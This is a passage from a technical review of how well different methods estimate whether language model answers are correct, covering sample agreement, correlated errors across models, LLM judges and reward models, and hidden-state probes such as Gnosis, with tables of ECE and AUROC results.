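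The experiment was repeated on five newer open models, including Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, using the same procedure for each. This time the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests. For these models, wrong majorities therefore look like the result of random draws from a distribution that favours a wrong answer.

The unexplained agreement on AIME may come from the students' different prompts. When Zhang and colleagues let a model's preferences vary between sets of samples, their simulation produced more than enough agreement to account for it. If prompts do change which wrong answer a model tends to give, mixing prompts would expose some errors that repeating a single prompt would not, but it would still miss the errors that GPT-4.1 made for every student.

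### Reasoning models

The GPT-4.1 models are not reasoning models, but Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models that reason internally. It used ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions:

| Model | ECE | Error rate where at least 80% of samples agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.24 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.35 | 36% |

Opus had an average agreement of 0.94 but an accuracy of 58%, compared with 63% for Sonnet. The check shows that confident errors persist in newer models. It is weak evidence that they are worse in the larger one, because the difference in accuracy is only about two questions and Ding couldn't control the temperature.

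Althoubi compared Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning better because the weights stay the same. On 500 MATH problems, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched, from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter one. But reasoning also reduced errors. Across five tests, the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

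On the MATH problems, reasoning lowered the AUROC of agreement only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.92 for the smaller model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the larger one. Agreement therefore still separated right answers from wrong ones well on these problems, even though the remaining errors were harder to detect.

Reasoning can also improve the calibration of agreement. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, reasoning lowered the ECE of agreement in all 16 comparisons. For Gemma 3 4B on MathVista, a test of math problems with images, ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.27. Higher accuracy could explain some of this improvement, as it did for GPT-4.1 mini.

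### What a second model's agreement is worth

A second model can catch an error that the first makes every time, unless it makes the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

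Ding found a similar overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same option on ten of them, or 71%. Each model's preference for certain letters would alone have produced a match only 38% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 chose the same option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

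Both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model is right 80% of the time. The chance that an answer is right when both give it depends on this correlation and on how often two wrong answers match:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Agreed answer is right, if wrong answers match 60% of the time | Agreed answer is right, if wrong answers always match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% | 94% |
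| 0.3 | 9% | 93% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 87% | 80% |

A second model's agreement is therefore useful evidence unless the two models make exactly the same errors. But when their errors have a correlation of 0.3, an answer they agree on is about twice as likely to be wrong as it would be if the errors were independent.

Checking a model's answers with a model from another family may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true-or-false claims and used probes to read each model's verdict. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered as well as their independence, so a checker's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its different training.

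Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as confident agreement on the truth.

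Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

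Two models may be less likely to make the same error when answers are open-ended, because there are more ways to be wrong. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This figure isn't comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because its denominator includes questions that Llama answered correctly.

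Agreement between models also appears more reliable on math than on science. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on six of 198 GPQA questions but on none of 530 math problems. Four of the six were genuine errors from shared conventions or assumptions, such as a standard way of reporting enthalpy in chemistry. The true rate of unanimous errors on math could still be as high as about 0.6%.

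## How well calibrated are external judges?

An external judge reads a proposed answer and decides whether it is right, whereas each model on a panel answers the question itself. Researchers must turn the judge's verdict into a probability before they can measure its calibration, and the method they choose affects the result.

### From a verdict to a number

A judge could score the answer "Canberra" in any of these ways:

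| Method | What the judge produces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | "0.9" | 0.90 |
| Yes/no probability | 0.72 for "yes", 0.08 for "no" | 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 |
| Three-level label | "Uncertain" | 0.50 |
| Repeated verdicts | "Correct" in four of five runs | 0.80 |
| Reward model | A score of 2.2 | 1 / (1 + e^−2.2) = 0.90 |

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, asked models for a written confidence score from 1 to 10, then subtracted 1 and divided by 9 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The models rated their confidence in the verdict, not in the answer, so a judge that is 89% sure an answer is wrong gives it an 11% chance of being right.

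The yes/no probability is calculated like P(True), after adding up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes". It is much more informative than the verdict alone. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.87 for the probability and 0.58 for the bare verdict when Qwen2.5 7B judged its own answers to GSM8K. The three-level labels that Bouchard and Chauhan use are nearly as coarse as a bare verdict.

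Repeated verdicts show whether a judge's decision is stable. *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wagner, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger test, in which the judge writes an argument for each possible verdict, then chooses a verdict after reading each argument. If the probability of "correct" is 0.95 after the argument for it and 0.85 after the argument against, the average is 0.90 and the verdict counts as low uncertainty. If the second figure is 0.10, the verdict depends on which argument the judge has just read, and it counts as high uncertainty. Low-uncertainty verdicts were more accurate, but the method only labels uncertainty as low or high and doesn't give a probability.

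A reward model's score is the hardest to interpret, because the usual training method gives meaning only to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Applying the formula to a single score therefore gives the chance that people would prefer the response to an imaginary one with a score of zero, not the chance that it is correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that a Skywork reward model's converted scores averaged 0.90 on a set of answers of which 47% were right, with an ECE of 0.455.

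### The base-rate problem

Even a judge with fixed error rates can be calibrated on one test and miscalibrated on another. Let a be the share of answers that are right, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted answer is right:

P(right | "correct") = s × a / (s × a + f × (1 − a))

For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both right and wrong answers, s is 0.9 and f is 0.1. The last two columns assume that it always scores "correct" as 0.9 and "incorrect" as 0.1:

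| Share of answers that are right | Chance of being right after "correct" | Chance of being right after "incorrect" | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 5% | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 99% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The judge ranks answers equally well on all three tests but is calibrated only on the second. On the easiest test, half the answers it rejects are right. No fixed pair of scores can be calibrated on all three.

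If the judge's error rates stay the same, someone who knows the new accuracy can correct the scores. In this example, a "correct" verdict always multiplies the odds that an answer is right by nine, so only the starting odds need to change. But harder questions tend to make the judge less reliable too. If it accepted 30% rather than 10% of wrong answers on the first test, an answer it judged "correct" would have a 56% chance of being right, not 79%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves error rates that vary with difficulty to future work.

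Agnihotri and Kapoor's company, FuturixAI, built a judge by adding a trained output layer to Qwen3.8 27B. They recalibrated it on 1,024 answers to MATH problems, 36% of which were right, and then used it to score answers from Qwen3 1.7B while that model was in training. On the ordinary training problems, the judge was slightly underconfident, with average scores 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. Before training, the small model had answered 72% of a test set of similar problems correctly, compared with the 36% of answers that were right in the recalibration data.

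In a separate run on problems that the small model mostly failed, the same judge was overconfident. Its average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Both errors are in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts. If only the accuracy had changed, from 36% to 17%, a score of 0.50 should have become 0.27. But the judge's AUROC was also lower on the hard problems (0.89, compared with 0.96), so accuracy was not the only thing that changed.

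### Moving a correction between tests

Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a judge's calibration error is at least as large as the gap between its average score and the true accuracy. For example, a judge whose scores average 0.7 on a test where 30% of the answers are right has a calibration error of at least 0.4. A small gap doesn't show that a judge is well calibrated, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low.

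They also tested whether a correction learned on one kind of task works on another. Eight small judges, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, wrote scores for answers from eight sets of tasks, including GSM8K, reading comprehension and code. These are averages over all 448 combinations of judge, original task and new task:

| Correction | ECE | Combinations with a worse Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | – |
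| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | 0.37 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | 0.28 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, adjusted for an estimate of the new accuracy | 0.44 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 answers from the new task | 0.25 | 9% |

The adjustment for accuracy applies the base-rate correction but estimates the new accuracy from the judge's scores alone. It helped in simulations where only the accuracy changed. On real tasks it hurt more than it helped, which suggests that the judges' error rates changed too. Using 16 graded answers from the new task worked better than any correction taken from a single other task.

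Each ECE comes from only 24 answers, so chance accounts for part of it. Afrin and Shihab also say the judge's input included the reference answer, which should make judging easier. The judges did badly anyway, with an average AUROC of 0.61.

A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, started with better scores. Platt scaling fitted on another task made them worse on average, but fitting it on 16 answers from the new task improved them. Similarly, Agnihotri and Kapoor found that a correction learned on MATH increased the ECE of Qwen3.8 27B's ordinary yes/no probabilities on all four other tests they tried, though it reduced the ECE of their own judge on all four.

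### Checking a calculation and knowing a fact

A judge can check a math answer without having seen the problem before, either by solving the problem again and comparing the results or by looking for a mistake in the working. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested the second approach by asking their judge for the first wrong step in each of 800 failed solutions. The small model then tried to finish each solution, and succeeded 13.3% of the time when it started just before that step and 6.9% when it started just after. With randomly chosen steps the two rates were almost the same (9.1% and 9.7%), so the judge was finding real errors without an answer key.

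A short factual answer usually has no working for a judge to check. If a model names the wrong birthplace for an obscure painter, the judge can reject the answer only if it knows something about the painter. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) points out that a judge may lack the fact or recall it wrongly, and that its verdict doesn't show either problem.

Their remedy is to let the judge search the web when it is uncertain. The judge first gives a verdict from memory, which the program accepts if the judge's uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise the judge reads search results and gives a new verdict, which has its own threshold. If its uncertainty is still too high, the program leaves the answer for a person to judge. With a target error rate of 20%, Qwen3 14B judged about 45% of the TriviaQA answers from memory and needed to search for the rest.

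Badshah and colleagues choose the thresholds on graded examples, using an exact upper limit on the error rate. If ten of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the true error rate is at most about 16% with 95% confidence, so those thresholds would meet the 20% target. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one weakens the guarantee, and they also report a stricter version that accounts for this. Both versions apply only to questions like the graded ones. They limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong but don't calibrate the judge's individual scores.

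Judging science answers and code can also require knowledge or tests that a judge lacks. When Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave a raw score above 0.9, the answer was right 87% of the time on MATH but only 76% on GPQA and 74% on a coding test. The GPQA figure comes from just 49 answers. The researchers attribute the errors to the limited knowledge of a 27-billion-parameter model and the difficulty of spotting a bug without running the code.

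### Written confidence and repeated verdicts

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared three ways of measuring a judge's confidence in its own verdict. Seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters graded students' science answers, deciding whether each one met a specific requirement:

| Score | Average ECE | Average Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.166 | 0.223 | 0.57–0.64 |
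| Agreement among five verdicts | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Token probability of the verdict | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.56–0.66 |

Written confidence had the lowest ECE on all three datasets, for both small and large models. Repeating the verdict took five times as much computation and was less well calibrated, because the verdicts rarely changed. All five verdicts agreed 89.5% of the time, so agreement averaged about 0.97, but the verdicts were right only about 74% of the time. This gap accounts for almost all of the ECE of 0.229.

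None of the three scores was good enough to use as a probability. Always predicting 74% would have given a Brier score of about 0.19, better than any of them. Token probabilities had a higher ECE than written confidence, but they ranked the large models' verdicts slightly better on two of the three datasets, so recalibration might put token probabilities ahead.

These judges had a requirement to check against, unlike judges of open-ended answers with no reference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar result for a judge choosing the better of two responses. Over 490 pairs, the average gap per bin was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. That average gives every bin equal weight, so a few answers in a sparse bin could change it a lot.

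### Scoring unfinished math solutions

A process reward model scores a solution after each step, so it can judge an unfinished one. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, treat this score as the probability that the model writing the solution will reach the right answer. To estimate the true probability, they had the same model finish each partial solution many times and counted how often it reached the right answer.

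They mainly tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was often overconfident. These are its ECEs for three of the six models whose solutions it scored, before and after their correction:

| Model writing the solution | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

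The reward model is given the problem and the steps so far, but not which model will write the rest. A strong model might correctly finish a solution that a weak one would get wrong, so the same score can be accurate for one model and much too high for another. Temperature scaling fitted on MATH problems did not fix this on AIME, because it applies the same adjustment to every score. Park and colleagues instead retrained the reward model's output layer on the results of the repeated attempts, so that the correction can depend on the problem and on how far the solution has progressed.

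The near-perfect result for Llama 3.2 1B on AIME is weak evidence of good calibration. The model solved only 0.4% of the problems, so scoring every problem zero would also give an ECE of about 0.004. The result for the distilled DeepSeek model is better evidence because that model solved 14% of the problems. Scoring every problem zero would then give an ECE of about 0.14, twice the corrected figure.

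Overconfidence has a practical cost when a program uses the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt at a problem has a 50% chance of success, a program needs seven attempts for a 99% chance of solving it. If each attempt has a 10% chance, it needs 44. A program that estimates the chance at 50% when it is really 10% will make only seven attempts and have a 52% chance of solving the problem.

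The raw scores were so high that the program made only about one attempt per MATH500 problem. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, choosing the best of 64 attempts gave an accuracy of 85.4%, but stopping early based on raw scores reduced it to 79.9%. With corrected scores, the program used 23% of the attempts and reached 83.7%. It used a cautious estimate of p, which the true value should exceed about 90% of the time.

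### Judges' biases

A judge's score can depend on things unrelated to correctness, such as the order of the options in the prompt. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore ask their question twice, once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" first, and average the results. Without the averaging, the accuracy of Qwen3.8 27B's ordinary yes/no judgments fell by 5.4 points on their main test and 8.8 points on another, while that of the trained output layer fell by at most 0.8 points.

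Judges can also favor longer responses, as Gulati and Wunder note. Hiding a response's wording from the judge is a hard way to remove this kind of bias, because the wording contains useful clues. For example, hedging or a confused explanation can reveal that an answer is doubtful. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalized Correctness Models* that judges predicted correctness less accurately when they saw only the chosen option instead of the full response.

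A third bias is self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognize their own text and favor it. If a model raises the scores of all its own answers by the same amount, it can still rank them correctly, but the scores will be too high and comparisons with another model's answers will be unfair.

### Does a model judge its own answers better?

A model might still be the best judge of its own answers if it has information that no other model has. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. The questions came from the multiple-choice test MMLU, but the models answered in free text. Qwen was the better judge of both models' answers. It was also more accurate on MMLU (83.5% compared with Llama's 78.3%), so knowledge of the subject mattered more than having written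 the answer.

To remove the effect of knowledge, the researchers asked each model to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate.

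They then trained one small model, Qwen3 8B, on graded answers from eight models. On MMLU, it judged other models' answers better than those models did with P(True):

| Model that answered | ECE, own P(True) | ECE, trained judge | AUROC, own P(True) | AUROC, trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.584 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.074 | 0.029 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.643 | 0.876 |

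The judge's training included no answers from Qwen3 32B or Phi-3 mini, so at least some of what it learned applies across models. But it was trained on thousands of graded answers and P(True) uses none, so a closer comparison is with a copy of Qwen3 8B trained only on its own graded answers. When judging its own answers, that copy had an ECE of 0.035 and an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.021 and 0.867 for the judge trained on answers from all eight models. That judge had more examples to learn from, but if models had a large advantage in judging their own answers, the copy should have done better against it.

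These experiments test what a model can infer from reading a finished answer, not whether its activations while writing the answer contained more information. Most of the evidence comes from one multiple-choice test.

Gulati and Wunder studied self-judging on math, where each of three models judged its own solutions. They compared the yes/no probability with a probe that reads the model's activations just before it gives its verdict. The probe had learned from several thousand graded solutions to problems from the same test:

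| Model | Test | Wrong answers | AUROC, yes/no probability | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 6% | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 8% | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 18% | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 18% | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 27% | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 49% | 0.696 | 0.865 |

The probe ranked answers better than the yes/no probability in five of the six cases, and the difference in the other was small enough to be chance. The judging model's activations therefore contained information about correctness that its yes/no probability did not fully reflect. But when the researchers trained the probe on one test and used it on the other, the yes/no probability ranked answers better in five of six cases. The two tests also used different numerical precision and length limits, so the change of problems may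 not be the only cause of this reversal.

They did not report calibration, because they trained the probe to rank answers, not to give probabilities. Their other figures show that some of the yes/no probabilities were badly calibrated. On MATH, 68% of Llama's probabilities were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. If those were well calibrated, no more than 2% of the verdicts they came with would be wrong. But about 47% of all Llama's verdicts were wrong, so even if every less extreme verdict was wrong, at least a fifth of the extreme ones were too.

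External judges also lose their calibration on a new test. When Xiao and colleagues used their MMLU-trained judge on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, as good as a TriviaQA-trained judge's, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained judge. Recalibrating the MMLU-trained judge with 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded answers, reduced its ECE to 0.031.

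## Can a small reader of hidden states beat a large judge?

A judge sees only the text of an answer. A probe reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer, which may contain information about correctness that is missing from the text. Gulati and Wunder's probes read a model's activations while it was judging finished solutions, but other probes read them while the model is answering. Running these probes takes almost no extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway, so a probe that performed as well as a large judge would need far less compute.

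### A probe on a single token

The simplest probe uses the hidden state at one token, which is the list of numbers that one of the model's layers produces there. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0, and the constant is −0.2. The total is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.6, which gives a probability of 0.83. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

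Developers fit the probe's weights to graded answers, usually by minimizing log loss, which they also use to train base models. Among answers to which the probe assigns the same probability, this loss is lowest when that probability equals the share that are right. Training the probe therefore directly encourages calibration, while training a reward model on preferences does not.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models. These models often reach an answer, write "wait" and try another approach, so one response can contain several intermediate answers. The researchers split each response at words like "wait", and Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer in each part and compared it with the answer key. The probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each part. The researchers also tried probes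 with an extra layer, but a simple weighted sum of the hidden state's values was often good enough.

Each probe was trained on at most 1,000 examples and tested on new problems from the same dataset. The ECE was 0.01 to 0.05 on GSM8K, 0.03 to 0.13 on MATH and 0.08 to 0.14 on AIME. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 on the three tests.

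These errors are lower than expected from the training method. Most intermediate answers from a strong model are right, so Zhang and colleagues weighted right and wrong answers differently in the loss to balance them. If 80% of the training answers are right, full balancing gives each right answer a quarter of the weight of a wrong one. The probe then minimizes the loss by giving a score of only 50% to an answer that has an 80% chance of being right. They tuned the strength of the balancing, which may have removed most of this distortion.

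The same kind of probe performed much worse on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not write long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning makes a model better at checking its own work. But the probe had only one training example per problem from the Instruct model and several from the reasoning model, so the amount of training data may explain part of the difference.

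### How Gnosis reads a whole response

A final-token probe ignores the hidden states at every earlier token. Gnosis, the small probe that Ghasemabadi and Niu compared with reward models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, uses the whole response. It has two kinds of input:

- **Hidden states.** Gnosis takes the last layer's hidden state at every token of the question and the response, then pools neighbouring tokens to shrink the sequence to 192 positions. An encoder looks for patterns among nearby positions, then condenses the whole sequence into a short summary.
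- **Attention maps.** Each of a model's attention heads produces a table of how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Gnosis takes these tables from every fifth layer and shrinks each one to a 256-by-256 grid. It describes the grid with a small image-recognition network and with fixed statistics, such as how concentrated the attention is and how much of it falls on nearby tokens. A second encoder combines the descriptions from all the heads.

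A final network combines the two summaries and outputs the probability that the answer is right. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters in total, while the reward models it was compared with have 8 billion. Versions of Gnosis with only one kind of input had these AUROCs for answers from Qwen3 1.7B:

| Input | Math | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
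| Attention maps only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Attention maps helped on math but added nothing beyond hidden states on TriviaQA, where answers are short. The way Gnosis summarizes the hidden states also matters. In the version that uses only hidden states, averaging them into a single list of numbers reduced the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.82. The scores in these design comparisons match those on the math test. If the researchers chose the design by its performance on that test, the math results are somewhat too favorable.

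Each model had its own trained copy of Gnosis. To produce the training data, each model answered about 14,000 competition-style math problems twice each and 40,000 TriviaQA questions once each, and a program graded the answers against the key. This requires questions with known answers but no human grading. For the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, generating the answers and training Gnosis took about 12 hours on two A100 processors and cost $25.

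### Gnosis against judges and token probabilities

The math test combined problems from the AMC 12 (a US high-school contest), AIME and HMMT. The TriviaQA test used 18,000 questions that Gnosis had not seen in training. Two of the judges were reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B. This table shows the ECE for three of the answering models:

| Score | Math, Qwen3 1.7B | Math, Qwen3 4B-Thinking | Math, gpt-oss-20B | TriviaQA, Qwen3 1.7B | TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B-Thinking | TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20B |
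|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Skywork, Llama | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Skywork, Qwen | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.17 (doubtful) | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 (doubtful) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gnosis | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Gnosis had the lowest ECE in five of the six columns. The exception was math with Qwen3 1.7B, where token probabilities were slightly better calibrated and token entropy was better still, with an ECE of 0.05. However, token entropy's AUROC was only 0.79, compared with 0.95 for Gnosis. Its confidence was about right on average, but it was much worse at identifying the wrong answers.

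The AUROCs on TriviaQA were closer:

| Score | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B-Thinking | Qwen3 4B-Instruct | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Skywork, Llama | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Skywork, Qwen | 0.84 | 0.73 (doubtful) | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gnosis | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Gemini ranked the smallest model's answers better than Gnosis did and had a higher Brier skill score (0.40 against 0.34). But Gemini's AUROC fell steadily as the answering models became more accurate. One possible reason is that a weak model gets many facts wrong that Gemini would get right, while a stronger model's errors are more often about facts that Gemini would also get wrong. Gnosis stores no facts about the world and relies on signs of uncertainty in the answering model. Its AUROC stayed within a narrow range.

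Several figures in the second version of the paper look like mistakes. For answers from Qwen3 4B-Thinking, the Qwen-based Skywork model has the same results on TriviaQA as on MMLU-Pro for four of five measures, and the fifth differs by only 0.01. The reported precision of low scores in identifying wrong answers is 0.43 on TriviaQA, but about 46% of the answers there were wrong, so picking answers at random would score about 0.46. The TriviaQA figures were probably copied from the MMLU-Pro ones.

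Gemini's figures for gpt-oss-20B on math are also inconsistent. Its reported ECE is 0.10, but its reported Brier skill score is −1.09, which means its squared error was more than twice that of a constant prediction. gpt-oss-20B got 55% of the problems it answered right, and at that accuracy a skill score of −1.09 would require an ECE of roughly 0.27 or more. Gemini's AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for Gnosis, comes from the same set of figures, so it is unclear whether Gemini ranked those answers better.

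A third, less important repetition is that CoE-C, an untrained score based on how hidden states change from layer to layer, has the same five figures on math for Qwen3 4B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20B.

### How fair was the comparison?

Gnosis was trained on thousands of graded TriviaQA answers from the model it was scoring, while the judges had no such examples. Recalibrating the judges would have made the comparison of ECEs fairer, but Ghasemabadi and Niu do not report doing so.

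On gpt-oss-20B's TriviaQA answers, the Qwen-based Skywork reward model had an ECE of 0.59, compared with 0.17 for Gnosis, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well (AUROC 0.82, compared with 0.83). Only 30% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.30 of Skywork's ECE. At least 0.29 must come from scores that were too low, which an engineer could correct by shifting all the scores upward.

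Gemini's instructions may have harmed its calibration too. Gemini had to score each answer's correctness from 0 (completely wrong) to 1 (perfectly correct), with 0.95 and 0.0 given as examples. The instructions don't mention probability or specify how often answers scored 0.7 should be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also no longer a strong judge. Its successor did much better on SimpleQA Verified, so a newer judge would recognize more factual errors.

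MMLU-Pro provides a fairer test, because Gnosis wasn't trained on its questions:

| Score | ECE, four models | AUROC, Qwen3 1.7B | AUROC, Qwen3 4B-Instruct | AUROC, gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15–0.24 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Gnosis | 0.05–0.11 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Gnosis was still better calibrated than Gemini for every model, so its low ECE does not come only from training on the same kind of question. Its advantage in ranking was smaller, and for gpt-oss-20B Gemini ranked the answers better. Gemini also had a higher Brier skill score for that model (0.22 against 0.07), despite its higher ECE. But MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and Gnosis still had the advantage of being trained on other answers from the same models.

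The math results are the least certain. The contests listed contain at most 190 different problems, so even a perfectly calibrated method could have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance. Most of Gnosis's scores are very high or very low, which reduces this effect, but a difference such as 0.09 versus 0.11 is still weak evidence that one method is better calibrated.

Dropping the responses without an answer makes the task different from the one a user faces. Qwen3 8B, which lost the most responses, got 49% of all the math problems right but 78% of the ones that remained. A method that can detect when a response won't reach an answer gets no credit for detecting the dropped ones. This affects both Gnosis and the judges, so it mainly limits how well the figures apply in practice rather than favoring one method. In the table of ECEs on math, only 5% to 11% of responses were dropped.

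#### Simpler methods that were missing or weak

Ghasemabadi and Niu did not test sample agreement, stated confidence or P(True). They did test the final-token probe, though only on Qwen3 1.7B:

| Test | AUROC, final token | AUROC, Gnosis | ECE, final token | ECE, Gnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

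They conclude that correctness is a property of the whole response rather than of its last token. But a simple probe can do much better on TriviaQA than the final-token probe did in their comparison. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained one on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and later trained the model to reproduce a probe's scores. The TriviaQA probe used a single weighted sum of the hidden state at the last token before the answer. The researchers chose the layer using separate questions, while Gnosis and the final-token probe it was compared with use only the last layer.

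For Qwen3 14B, this probe had an ECE of 0.015 on new TriviaQA questions, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. For Mistral's Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, the figures were 0.023 and 0.247. Ministral's Brier scores were 0.105 for the probe and 0.263 for stated confidence. About 66% of Ministral's answers were right, so always predicting 66% would have scored about 0.22, which is far worse than the probe but better than stated confidence.

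The models are different, so the ECE of 0.015 isn't directly comparable with Gnosis's. But it shows that good calibration on familiar questions doesn't require reading every token or any attention maps. A fair test of Gnosis's design would compare it with the simple probe on the same model, using the probe's best layer and position.

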